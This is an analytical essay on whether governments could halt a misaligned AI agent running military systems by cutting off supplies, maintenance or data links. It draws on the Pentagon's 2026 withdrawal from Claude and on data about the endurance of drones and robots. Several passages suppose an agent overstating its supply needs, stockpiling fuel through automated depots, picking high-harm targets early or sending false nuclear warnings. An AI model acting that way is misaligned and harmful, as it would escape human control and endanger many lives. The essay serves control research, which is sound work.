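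On 5 October, 220 days after the order, the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products. MeriTalk's *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI* carries the same statement. People familiar with the matter told the BBC that the military was still using Claude the week before, for intelligence work and for operations against Iran. The BBC's report, carried by MyJoyOnline as *Pentagon stops using Anthropic AI tools after blacklisting company, BBC told*, found no clear reason why the Pentagon had missed its own late-August deadline.

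Much of the military's use of Claude ran through the Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that organises intelligence and other data. Accounts differ on how hard it was to remove Claude from Maven. Michael said that all the work on Maven had moved to other models months earlier. Lauren Kahn, a former defence official now at Georgetown University, told the BBC that Claude's deep integration would have made it hard to remove quickly. It isn't clear who is right, because Michael had an interest in describing a smooth transition and several of the BBC's sources were anonymous.

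The 220 days are the time an army took to replace a supply while it went on fighting. They don't measure endurance, because nothing was running out. The Pentagon could probably have blocked Claude on the first day, as the personnel office did, if it had been willing to accept worse intelligence at the start of a war. It surely would have done so if the system had been attacking its own side. But if a misaligned agent's conduct looked like ordinary war, officials might be just as reluctant to cut it off, even after some of them had begun to distrust it. The worked example has the same difficulty, since an enemy attack made the drone unit too valuable to cut off. In Claude's case, the difficulty arose even though the President had publicly ordered its removal.

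In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the prospect of the court managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict".

### Reducing the dependence

The Pentagon adapted by signing contracts with other suppliers, including Google, OpenAI and xAI. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, because any supplier might fall behind the others. He also said that soldiers who used Maven liked newer versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT much better than Claude.

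The Pentagon had found a second supplier, which in Emerson's terms made it less dependent on the first. If an AI agent were misaligned, a second model could take over from it, as human crews kept in reserve could, but only if the second model didn't share the fault. If several companies trained their models in similar ways, the replacement might misbehave in the same situations as the original.

Changing suppliers may not have got the Pentagon the terms it wanted. Hegseth's department had required an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. But OpenAI said in July that its Pentagon contracts do not allow its technology to be used to direct autonomous weapons or for mass domestic surveillance, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The two are hard to reconcile without knowing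 the wording of the contracts. If OpenAI's description is accurate, the military spent seven months changing suppliers and ended up with similar restrictions.

### What the maker of a model can switch off

In a memo of 2 March, Michael justified the designation by warning that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation. Anthropic presented evidence in the California case that it could not, and the government did not rebut that evidence. Once the company has delivered a model, it cannot "access, alter, or shut down" the military's copy or see what users ask. The restrictions on use existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them.

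Starlink's users need the operator's network every time they connect, so the operator can stop the service at any time. A buyer who has a copy of an AI model can keep using it after a dispute with the maker. The copy doesn't run down as fuel does, so how long it can work depends on power and hardware, which the maker doesn't provide.

The maker of an AI model can withhold the next version. Claude's users cannot update it like ordinary software. Anthropic has to train a new model, which replaces the old one after the Pentagon and outside cloud companies have tested it. An army that lost access to new versions would keep the one it had and gradually fall behind. That could matter a great deal over several years, but it would not stop an agent that was already misbehaving.

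The maker's training also continues to affect a model after delivery. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the majority in the D.C. Circuit relied on this when it upheld the designation, because Anthropic's training of Claude could constrain military operations even if the company had no access to the deployed model. The Pentagon feared that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the court thought Anthropic could in theory send updates, though the government had abandoned its claim that the company could manipulate the version already in service.

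There is more worry about refusals than evidence of them. The main incident in the California record was in 2025 at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a public health agency. The ordinary commercial Claude refused some of the agency's requests, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The incident provides little evidence of how often the military version would refuse.

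Still, the worry suggests that the state also depends on the model, which can withhold its work by declining a task. The refusal may come from training alone rather than bargaining, but a commander with no other model has the same problem either way. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier in itself than any other "black box" model, so its replacements could presumably refuse at a bad moment too.

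### Who holds the switch

The Pentagon and its contractors physically controlled whether the copies of Claude on military systems ran. The lawsuits were about who had the legal right to use that control, and against whom.

Hegseth had invoked two laws. One covers the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage a national security system. On 27 August Judge Lin ruled that Anthropic didn't fit that description, and she overturned both the designation under that law and the ban on contractors doing business with the company. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own AI suppliers. The other law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, refers to "any person". On 25 September the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one that this law does not require bad intent, and upheld the exclusion. Steptoe reports that the dissenting judge thought the law did require it.

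On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems.

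If the ruling stands, it could discourage companies from keeping any ability to switch off what they supply. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* reads the ruling as covering a supplier's power to deny or limit functions that the government considers necessary, even if the supplier is not hostile. A company that built a remote shutdown into a military model would have that power, even if it intended the shutdown to protect against a misaligned agent.

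A company that holds the switch may be readier than a ministry to turn the weapon off, because it doesn't need the weapon to win a battle. But voters can't remove the company's executives, and it may use the switch for purposes of its own. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its two limits. Judge Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its terms of use. Even an arrangement for exceptions would be awkward if the call came during an attack. A government can also pressure a domestic company, as Hegseth did when he raised the Defense Production Act, so the company may lose control of the switch in a serious dispute.

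When the supplier is foreign, the buyer has less power over it. Poland signed a five-year deal for Palantir's Maven on 27 November 2026, worth about $300 million. Its defence minister said that the servers and data would stay with the Polish armed forces, which would hold "all the keys". Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*, a newsletter about Palantir, points out that nobody has independently checked this claim, and that the location of the servers does not determine who writes and updates the software. If the minister is right, Poland can turn its system off whenever it wants, but it still needs Palantir to keep the system current for the five years.

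Each additional party that can stop the supply, whether a company, an ally, a minister or a court, also gives an agent more reason to doubt that following orders will keep it in service. In 2026 an agent built on Claude could have carried out every order and still lost its place in the American armed forces because its maker and its user disagreed about a contract, and no commander could have guaranteed that it would stay.

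### Soldiers and agents

The disputes so far have been between people, and some of what makes people yield has no obvious counterpart in an AI agent. Soldiers need food and pay. A hungry regiment usually weakens over days, which gives its officers time to reconsider, whereas a computer works normally until the power fails. Soldiers and executives also fear prison. Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it was unhelpful during the phase-out. A threat of prison would affect an AI agent only if it led to outcomes that the agent's planning ranks lower.

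Anthropic could also go to court, and it won one of its two cases. A company deciding whether to give in can count on judges to enforce at least part of a bargain. An AI agent has no comparable authority to appeal to, so it has another reason to doubt the state's promises.

The chance that some soldiers will refuse to join a mutiny often helps the government. Fifty drone units running copies of the same model are more likely than soldiers to act alike, though they might diverge if they received different information. Cutting off a single site is also less effective, because another copy of the model may be running elsewhere.

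But if a new version of a model misbehaves, the state can go back to an earlier one, provided it kept a copy and the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. It can't restore soldiers' earlier loyalty in this way. A deployed Claude model does not change by itself, so a version that passed its tests in March is the same in September.

Rationing carries over to military AI better than threats to cut off supplies do. A ruler who fears a coup can keep the army's ammunition in a separately guarded depot and hand out a few days' worth at a time. This limits in advance how long mutinous troops could fight, so it works even if nobody believes a threat. But loyal troops also have less to fight with if a foreign enemy attacks, and officers who see that the ruler distrusts them may become more inclined to plot.

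Small deliveries would also limit how long AI agents could operate. A planning agent, unlike a simple drone, might overstate its needs to get around this limit, so the state would still have to check its requests.

The Pentagon's slow withdrawal from Claude also suggests how hard a misaligned model would be to remove. The delay came from the people and software that relied on Claude, not from any human trait in the model, and nobody has reported that Claude resisted. Those people and software would be just as hard to switch to an alternative if the model were misaligned. An army could measure its dependence in peacetime by holding exercises with one of its models switched off and recording which tasks stop and how long people take to resume them by other means.

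## How long can uncrewed weapons fight without fuel, ammunition and repair?

Once supplies and repairs are cut off, an uncrewed vehicle can fight only until it runs out of energy or munitions or its moving parts fail. A copy of a program does not burn fuel or wear out, which is why Claude kept working after relations between its maker and the Pentagon broke down.

Armed forces and manufacturers rarely publish how long uncrewed weapons can fight without resupply or repair. They usually publish how long a single vehicle can stay out before it needs refuelling or servicing. This figure can understate endurance, because a unit with stocks can send its vehicles out again, or overstate it, because a vehicle that still moves may have run out of ammunition.

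### Published figures

Some figures come from trials. Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) reports that the US Navy ran the T38 Devil Ray, an uncrewed boat, off California with nobody aboard and no escort. AALTO (2025), an Airbus subsidiary, timed a flight of its own solar aircraft, the Zephyr. The figure for the MQ-9 Reaper, a large American armed drone, however, is a specification in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Reaper*.

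Two other figures need more caution. The figure for Defiant, a 55-metre ship with no room for a crew, is a design target in *NOMARS USX-1 Defiant By the numbers* (2026) from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The figure for the Droid TW 12.7, a Ukrainian tracked robot with a heavy machine gun, is the interval at which soldiers serviced it in combat, according to its unit's commander, in an interview reprinted by Charter97 (2026).

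| System | Time without refuelling or service | Basis | What it can attack with |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way attack drone | Minutes to several hours, in one flight | Typical of the type | Its own warhead, once |
| MQ-9 Reaper | 27 hours, or 34 for the extended-range version | Specification, Air & Space Forces Magazine | Up to eight Hellfire missiles, or guided bombs |
| Droid TW 12.7 | About 2 days | Combat use, Charter97 | A machine gun with 300 rounds |
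| T38 Devil Ray | 8 days | Navy trial, Shephard Media | No weapon reported in the trial |
| Zephyr | 67 days | Maker's record flight, AALTO | Nothing |
| Defiant | Up to a year | Design target, DARPA | Whatever fits in 60 tonnes of payload |

The one-way drones include loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to hit.

A machine that can keep moving for a long time can't necessarily keep attacking for that long. The Zephyr stayed up for over two months in early 2025 with equipment for testing communications, and AALTO offers it for work such as surveillance and border protection. It could help other weapons by finding targets, but it couldn't hit anything itself. A Reaper could fire all eight of its missiles in its first hour over a target and then fly for another day, but only for surveillance.

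Washington Technology's *A Ukrainian ground robot defended a position from Russian assault* (2026) reports that a Droid robot defended an intersection for 45 days in the summer of 2025, with its operator about 10 km away. This does not show that the robot could fight that long without resupply. Its turret holds 300 rounds, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat robot equipped with Browning 12.7 mm heavy machine gun*, and a gun of that type fires several hundred rounds a minute, so the robot could have used them all in less than a minute of continuous fire.

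The robot lasted 45 days because a crew about 4 km behind the line of contact serviced it every two days, about 22 times in all. Each service took four hours at first and two hours once the unit had bought spare batteries. Without the crew, the robot would probably have lasted days instead of weeks, although nobody seems to have tested this.

An uncrewed weapon uses much less energy waiting than moving. A robot that sits at a crossroads with its motors off needs power only for its cameras, radio and computer, and it uses no ammunition until somebody comes. It may therefore still be able to attack after it can no longer move. A landmine is the extreme case, since it can't move at all and may still kill someone decades after it was laid. An autonomous gun that mostly waits falls somewhere between a mine and a vehicle, so an army that cuts off the gun's supplies can't assume it is safe to approach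 once it stops moving.

### Energy

A vehicle leaves base with a fixed amount of energy, uses it at a rate that depends mostly on its speed and weight, and then has to get more. A long range can amount to only a few weeks of operation. Naval Technology gives the uncrewed ship Defiant a range of 7,000 nautical miles and a top speed of 20 knots. At 10 knots it would cover that distance in 700 hours, or 29 days. It would have to average 0.8 knots, slower than walking pace, to make that range last a year.

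DARPA's one-year target is mainly about reliability, because a ship patrolling at a useful speed would need to refuel several times in that year unless it drifted for most of it.

Refuelling uncrewed vessels at sea still takes people. *US destroyer practices at-sea drone refueling* (Barrett, 2026) reports that sailors had to board the Seahawk, a 145-ton uncrewed vessel, when the destroyer USS Chafee refuelled it on 11 September 2026. It was the second such refuelling that year. DARPA wants to remove the need for sailors to go aboard, partly because it is dangerous for them. In December 2024 it tested a compact refuelling station with two other uncrewed vessels. The test involved handling the lines, connecting a probe and pumping water in place of fuel. TWZ says the system needs nobody on the receiving ship. The supplying ship may still have a crew, as Army Recognition says that Defiant has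 shown automated fuelling with a manned oiler.

If a ship being refueled at sea has no crew, the navy loses one chance to stop the refueling, but it still decides whether to send the oiler. If the oiler is also uncrewed, the decision falls to the people who fill its tanks in port.

Solar power can replace fuel deliveries, but only for machines that use little energy. A square metre of good panels collects roughly 1 kilowatt-hour on a sunny day. A small quadcopter's battery holds perhaps a fifth of that, so one square metre could charge about five of them a day. The Reaper's engine delivers up to 900 horsepower, or about 670 kilowatts, so an hour at full power uses as much energy as about 670 square metres of panels collect in a day. Its wings could not hold nearly enough panels, even for the lower power it uses when cruising.

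This makes small battery-powered drones the armed systems most likely to keep operating through a fuel cut-off, as the invented drone unit did once it had solar panels. The Zephyr can do so too because it is very light, but that means it can carry very little. Heavier vehicles that have to go fast or carry much armour will still need fuel, or a charging station that somebody supplies.

A nuclear reactor could power a large vehicle for years without refueling, as it already does in submarines. Their crews usually run out of food long before the reactor runs out of fuel. An uncrewed submarine wouldn't need food, but it would still need torpedoes, and its pumps and valves would wear out with nobody aboard to fix them.

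### Munitions

To reload a Reaper, a ground crew lifts each missile onto its rail and connects it. This is harder to automate than refueling because the missiles and bombs are heavy, explosive and vary in shape.

One-way drones need no reloading, so the number of attacks a force can make after its supplies are cut off depends on the size of its stockpile, which can be very large. Military Times' *Ukraine to field 25,000 ground robots in push to replace soldiers* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry spent about $330 million between January and late April 2026 to send more than 181,000 drones, ground robots and electronic warfare systems to the front through an online ordering system. That is about 1,600 items a day, at an average price of about $1,800 each. For the price of a few fighter jets, an army could stockpile more drones than its soldiers could launch in months.

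Ground robots have followed the same path on a smaller scale. The Modern War Institute, at the US Military Academy, says Ukrainian industry delivered 15,000 of them to the front in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before. By late August 2026 the ministry had signed contracts for over 22,000 more, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), a report by the Ukrainian outlet Censor.NET. The ministry called this almost twice the total for 2025, which doesn't quite match the institute's figure of 15,000. Frontline units also buy their own robots, so the two totals for 2025 may not cover the same robots.

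How long a stock of robots lasts depends heavily on the enemy. One Ukrainian brigade was losing two to five ground robots a day in late 2025, according to the head of the manufacturer Tencore in an interview cited in *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026). At that rate, a hundred robots would last 20 to 50 days. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots in that attack, which took place in the autumn of 2026.

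Figures for enemy losses are hard to trust. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine says it hit over 4,000 Russian ground robots in 2026*, points out that the Ukrainian General Staff's count for the almost five years since 2022 is 3,213, fewer than the 4,000 claimed for 2026 alone. Robots that were hit and later repaired might explain part of the difference.

An AI agent that stopped fighting its state's war might not suffer these losses. If it pulled its robots back from the front, fewer would face Russian-style drone ambushes, and its stock of robots would last longer than the army predicts in its planning tables. Its own army would presumably attack them, but that is a different restraint from cutting off supplies.

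Stored drones also lose value as the enemy finds ways to counter them. Bidochko warns Western armies against a purchasing system that can't handle weapons that will be "obsolete by spring". The workshops in Ukrainian drone battalions change radio frequencies and software whenever the Russians bring in new jammers. If a misaligned agent were cut off from those engineers, its drones would become less and less useful against an enemy with modern defences, though they would work as well as ever against a town without them.

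### Wear and repair

Fuel runs out at a time that an engineer can predict. Parts fail at random, so the question is how likely a machine is to be still working after a given time. If breakdowns that would stop it come on average once every M hours, and the risk stays the same throughout, the chance that it is still running after t hours is:

P = e^(−t/M)

The Devil Ray, an uncrewed boat, ran for 192 hours, or eight days. To have a 90% chance of lasting that long, a boat needs an average of about 1,800 hours (76 days) between breakdowns that would stop it. For a 90% chance of lasting a year, it would need 83,000 hours, or nine and a half years. Designers therefore can't extend a boat's endurance to a year just by fitting larger fuel tanks, because it would also have to break down far less often.

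One solution is to carry spares that are already connected. Naval Technology reports that Defiant's trials involve four generators of 200 kilowatts each. Suppose, for illustration, that each generator has a 70% chance of surviving the year and that the ship can run on any two. The ship would then have a 92% chance of still having enough power at the end of the year, compared with 70% if it relied on a single generator. The 92% figure holds only if the generators fail independently, and a tank of dirty fuel could stop all four at once.

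Defiant hasn't yet shown that it can last anything close to a year. The builders completed it in March 2025, and it made an autonomous ocean passage of 1,000 nautical miles that September. Engineers spent the following winter making it more robust, and it returned to the water in February 2026 for acceptance trials. In November, Arc, a marine technology company, announced that it would supply the ship's power management and electrical systems, according to Seapower Magazine's *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026). So DARPA was still changing some of the equipment that a year without repairs would depend on most. An older uncrewed vessel, the Sea Hunter, sailed more than 2,000 nautical miles on its own during a naval exercise in the summer of 2026, according to its maker in Defense Daily's *Leidos MUSVs Successfully Operated With Navy At RIMPAC, Carrier Strike Group*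 (2026). Sailing that distance probably takes one or two weeks.

The force of a threat to withhold a supply depends on how long the weapon can operate without it, compared with the time left in the campaign. In the worked example, threats stopped working once the unit could last for half of the remaining days. Without refuelling, a Reaper is out of action by the next day, so a threat to withhold its fuel could work in nearly any campaign. If Defiant really could go a year without repair, a threat to withhold its mechanics would have very little force in a war that either side expected to end within two years.

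### The people behind each vehicle

Keeping one Reaper or Predator patrol going around the clock took about 170 people, an Air Force spokesman said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Apples and Oranges*, when the older Predator was still flying. He put the figure for the Global Hawk, a larger, unarmed surveillance aircraft, at about 260, including some 160 image analysts. The U.S. Air Force was then flying 60 Reaper and Predator patrols a day, which at 170 people each required more than 10,000 people.

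The Guardian's *Staffing to operate a drone patrol of a single area* (2015) lists four aircraft, 14 pilots, 14 sensor operators, 30 people on the team that watches the video, and 77 maintenance workers across the various sites. AI could take over much of the flying and watching, but even if it did all of both, the patrol would still need most of the maintenance workers.

The US Air Force would probably welcome needing fewer people to operate its drones. AVweb's *Unmanned Aircraft Need Too Many People Says Air Force Commander* reports complaints that the Reaper needs too many people for work with special forces in isolated places. But as automation replaces the pilots and analysts, it also removes the people who see what the aircraft is doing. The remaining mechanics can ground the aircraft, but they mainly know its mechanical condition, so somebody would have to tell them if there was another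 reason to stop it flying.

Ground robots need fewer people each but break more often. Mud, rubble and mines damage their tracks and motors much faster than flying wears out a small aircraft. Ukrainian brigades therefore put workshops of ten to twelve people inside their drone battalions to repair robots within hours. The Modern War Institute argues that without such workshops, even the best robots become "disposable, one-shot systems" and units soon run out of them.

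These workshops can also make some replacement parts on the spot. A mobile repair vehicle developed by the Lithuanian Riflemen's Union, a volunteer defence organisation, costs about $36,000 and carries two technicians, a 3D printer and welding equipment. It can work for two days without support. Printing parts reduces dependence on the manufacturer, who may be thousands of miles away. It does little to reduce the need for people, because technicians still have to find the fault, fit the part and bring the material for the printer. The workshops also depend on factories for batteries, motors and chips.

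Printing spare parts at the front changes who can refuse to keep a battalion's robots running. A ministry that wanted to stop the robots could once have blocked a shipment of spares. With a printer at the front, it may need two technicians to stop work. They are close enough to notice if a robot behaves strangely, but they may also owe their lives to it, since it brings their water and carries out their wounded.

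### When robots bring the supplies

Ukraine's ground robots completed 31,398 missions in October 2026, up from 7,511 in January, according to defence ministry data reported in *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). The vast majority were simple supply runs. Robots do this work because small Russian drones have made the last stretch of road before the front too dangerous for trucks. The 3rd Assault Brigade's robots carried 300 tons in January 2026, ten times as much as a year earlier. At about 200 kg per trip, that is around 50 trips a day. Ukraine's defence minister wants robots to do all frontline logistics.

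Supply robots cover only the end of the route, so the army still depends on people to keep its machines supplied. According to Bidochko, large trucks bring ammunition, batteries and food to distribution points in the rear. People used to move the loads from there by pickup, then in smaller vehicles, and finally on foot. Robots now take over at the last point that a normal vehicle can reach with tolerable risk. The Bizon-L, which Ukraine approved in April 2026, carries 300 kg and has a range of 50 km, so it couldn't fetch its cargo from a distant factory even without enemy fire.

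People are involved in the last stretch of delivery too. Each additional drone generally requires another operator, and the head of Ark Robotics estimates that at most 1% of the systems in combat are truly autonomous. The Kyiv School of Economics Institute lists automatic loading and unloading among its near-term priorities, which suggests that people mostly do this by hand today. Delivery by uncrewed vehicle has become common in some brigades, but supply still depends on people everywhere on this front, including those who fill the depots.

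The distinction affects where a state could cut off supplies. The state can no longer count on drivers refusing to drive, but it can lock the depot or stop the trucks that fill it. Robots with a range of 50 km won't get around that for long.

An agent that controlled both the weapons and the supply robots could keep fighting for longer after a cut-off. Suppose its drone unit has 6 days of fuel and its robots can fetch another 30 days' worth from a nearby depot. If soldiers hand out the fuel, they can turn the robots away, and the unit can operate for only 6 days. If the depot's gates open to any robot with the right code, the unit can operate for 36 days, and the robots may collect extra loads without anyone noticing. A depot with a human storekeeper is slower and more expensive to run, but the storekeeper might ask why a unit needs so much fuel.

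Machines may come to supply other machines over longer distances. In July 2026 an uncrewed boat carried an armed robot to Russian-held Kinburn Spit and put it ashore to fight. The soldiers who ran the mission believe it was the first of its kind. It shows that a weapon can reach a battle without anyone accompanying it, though people had built, armed and fuelled both machines.

The Strategist's *Good in principle, but China's new military AI logistics are themselves targets* (2026) argues that an enemy could stop China's planned automated resupply by jamming the links that guide cargo drones, even if every drone were intact. Units would then rely on stocks placed in advance, whose size and location might no longer match what they needed. Commanders would also lose track of how much each unit had left. A state trying to stop its own agent by cutting off its supplies would then have to guess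 how long the agent could keep fighting.

When robots fail, people can take over their work again, though this has drawbacks. Vivdych reports Ukraine's claim that its strikes on Russian ground robots have forced Russia to go back to using soldiers and armoured vehicles for supply runs. The claim comes from one side in the war. If it is true, an army that has built up a robot fleet can still return to human delivery, as long as it has the soldiers and vehicles.

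### What a stocked force could do before it stops

Dubber and Lazar's comparison with an industrial accident was about a single platform. A force with full warehouses could do far more harm. The amount would depend on how many munitions it can reach, how quickly it can launch them, how often they hit, and how long it takes someone to stop it.

Suppose a depot holds 10,000 attack drones and can prepare and launch 500 a day, and one drone in five hits its target. If the state only stops new deliveries, the force can continue for 20 days and make 2,000 hits, as many as it would have made in that time with deliveries. If the state takes three days to notice the problem and then seizes the depot, the force launches 1,500 drones and makes 300 hits. That is still terrible, but seizing the depot prevents 85% of the harm.

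An army with small stocks and steady deliveries can therefore limit the damage by stopping the deliveries, but one with large stocks has to be able to cut the weapons off from what is already in the warehouse. It could store warheads apart from drones, or have people fit the warheads by hand. If each soldier could arm 50 drones a day, ten soldiers could keep up the launches in the example. All ten would have to be willing, and they would surely stop once they heard what the drones were hitting.

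These measures slow the army down when it needs to launch quickly. In Ukraine, where a unit may have only minutes to attack a pickup on a supply road, soldiers would probably keep some armed drones ready regardless of the rules. The harm possible before anyone could react would then depend on those drones. A state could limit their number, as a ruler afraid of a coup limits the ammunition in the barracks.

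The calculation also leaves out the agent's choice of targets. A few hundred hits on empty vehicles would do less harm than a handful on a hospital, a dam or a plant that stores chlorine. An agent that chose its targets well could do most of its damage on the first day, before even a perfect cut-off of supplies had much effect.

### Nuclear weapons

A single use of a nuclear weapon is enough for a catastrophe. A missile in its silo already has its fuel and warhead, and its flight takes well under an hour, so the state can't cut the flight short by withholding supplies. How long the system could last without resupply therefore makes no practical difference.

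Even nuclear weapons depend on supplies over many years. Many modern warheads use tritium, a form of hydrogen that has to be replaced because half of it decays about every twelve years. Batteries and electronics age too. A state that stopped all maintenance would probably disarm its missiles eventually, but this would take years, and the danger is a launch within the first hour.

Restraint on nuclear weapons has to come before their first use. Dubber and Lazar note that nuclear-armed states have publicly indicated that they would prefer to keep AI out of launch decisions, and conclude that the worst scenarios are politically disfavoured. They also mention that, since the 1980s, states have discussed a "dead hand", a system that would retaliate automatically if an attack killed the leadership. A government that feared such an attack would have a reason to go against its stated preference.

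Physical controls are more dependable than a preference. Many American warheads have locks that require a code, and launch procedures require more than one person. Such a lock works even against an agent that has fuel and everything else it needs except the code. But it would not stop an AI system from giving the people with the codes a false warning of an attack. A system that only reads radar data and writes reports needs no ammunition, and cutting off its supplies after a false alarm would be too late if those people had already believed it.

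## Does on-board computing free weapons from data links?

A drone that depends on a radio link can become useless within a second if the link fails, even with a full battery and a live warhead. Armed forces can stockpile fuel and spare parts in case deliveries stop, but they can't stockpile a connection. Designers decide whether a weapon needs a link to keep working, mainly through how much computing they put on board.

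### What the link carries

An operator uses the data link to tell the drone to turn, climb, attack or come back. The drone sends back video, its position and its battery level. Headquarters may also send new information about targets, and many weapons receive permission to fire over the link. Just Security describes one such drone, Anduril's Altius, as able to carry out a whole mission by itself. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack. The Altius therefore needs its link to attack because of a policy, and a change in that policy could remove the need.

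Operators of most drones use the data link to fly, navigate, identify targets and fire. In CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande therefore call it the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. When jamming, hills or distance break the link, most of these drones crash or drift off course. A strike by one small drone typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, a sensor operator, an engineer who prepares the payload and a commander who decides whether to attack.

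Even without enemy jamming, a drone that dives on a distant target can lose its link to the pilot in the last seconds, because the radios small drones use need a nearly clear line between the antennas. Over smooth ground, the horizon seen from a height of h metres is about 3.6 × √h kilometres away, which is 36 km from 100 metres up but only 5 km from 2 metres.

Engineers decide before launch whether a drone that loses its link will fly home, circle in the hope that the link comes back, land, or continue. Flying home saves the drone if it can still navigate. Circling uses up the battery, and landing may hand the drone to the enemy. Only continuing keeps the attack going, and how much of the attack the drone can complete depends on its computer. Early versions of the Switchblade 600, an American one-way drone, could chase a target that the operator had already selected. The Ukrainian quadcopters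 that struck airfields deep inside Russia in June 2025 could adjust their flight path after losing the signal and pick out targets by camera, although operators had chosen the target groups on their screens.

### What American policy requires

The latest published text of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), allows some weapons to keep attacking after their link fails. An autonomous weapon may do so within the time and area its commander intended. The directive calls for enough testing to give confidence that a weapon will finish its attack within those limits. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input", and without a link it can't get that input, so it has to stop at the limits.

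The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to approve most of them before development and again before the forces receive them. A weapon that follows its operator's choice of target while the data link works, but chooses its own targets if the link is lost, has an autonomous mode, so the requirement applies to it too. The 2012 version of the directive said that an uncrewed semi-autonomous weapon that lost its link must not attack anything an authorised operator hadn't already selected.

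Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security, points out that the directive's limit on time dates from 2012, while its limit on area was new in 2023. He also notes that the standard of proof became softer. Tests once had to "ensure" that weapons met these requirements and now have to "provide sufficient confidence" that they do. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the directive lists jamming and degraded communications among the possible causes of failure, and designers must keep both the chance and the consequences of failure low.

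Under the same directive, the armed forces must be able to deactivate an AI system in service that behaves in unintended ways. They probably couldn't do this to a drone in flight that has no receiver, unless a device on board could deactivate it. The directive doesn't cover unarmed vehicles, cyber capabilities or systems that aren't weapons. An agent that plans strikes from a data centre may fall outside it, and CSIS proposes widening the definition to include any software that can select and attack targets through the weapons it commands.

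The rule may soon change. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the directive to be updated within 90 days and reviewed every year after that. The update was due in early September, but no new text seems to have been public by early December.

### How jamming pushed both sides towards independence

Russia and Ukraine have answered each other's jammers in several ways, and these differ in how much control the operator keeps.

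A fibre-optic drone unreels a thin glass cable as it flies, usually for ten kilometres or more. The cable carries video and commands, so radio jamming has no effect on the drone. Russian units began using such drones in large numbers in 2024, and Ukrainian units followed. The operator sees clear video until impact and can call off the attack at any point before then. But the spool takes weight that could have gone to explosives or batteries, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits the drone's range. Fibre therefore suits an attack on a road behind the front far better than a 200 km flight.

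Machine vision takes over some of the pilot's work during the final approach. The operator marks a target on the screen, and the software finds the same patch of the image in each new frame and steers towards it. If jamming cuts the link 500 metres out, a drone that holds a course two degrees off will miss by about 17 metres, while a drone with this software can keep correcting its course all the way to the target. A person still chooses the target but can't cancel the attack once the link is lost.

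On longer flights, a drone needs to navigate without satellites, because jammers block satellite signals too. It can estimate its position by adding up the accelerations it measures, but small errors grow quickly. If its sensor reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, the estimate is off by ½ × 0.01 × 60² = 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. The drone can correct this by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. This works well over towns and road junctions but poorly over the sea, fresh snow or fog.

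There is little reliable evidence on how much on-board guidance improves accuracy. Ukraine's defence ministry claimed a tenfold rise in successful AI-guided strikes for 2026, but launching ten times as many drones could produce that rise with no change in the hit rate. Manufacturers quote hit rates for their guidance modules, but these are sales claims unless someone else ran the trial. A fair test would send drones with and without the software through the same jamming and count the misses as well as the hits.

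CSIS maintains that nobody has yet deployed a drone that can take a goal and work out everything else, including its route and how to strike. Yet the same paper calls Russia's V2U fully autonomous. The two claims are consistent if "fully autonomous" means only that the V2U meets the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, which requires much less than the ability to plan a mission.

### What fits on a drone

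Kott, Thomas and colleagues expected in *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (2018) that space, power and cooling would limit advanced agents on vehicles without a significant leap in technology. Chips have improved greatly since, but these limits still apply to small drones.

Memory is the easiest limit to calculate. An AI model consists of numbers called parameters, and a computer has to hold them in memory to run the model at a useful speed. With heavy compression, each parameter takes half a byte. The cheapest kit in Nvidia's Jetson Orin family, the kind of computer investigators found at Zaporizhzhia, has 8 gigabytes of memory, according to Nvidia's specifications. That is enough for at most 16 billion parameters, and in practice perhaps half that, because camera images and other software need room too.

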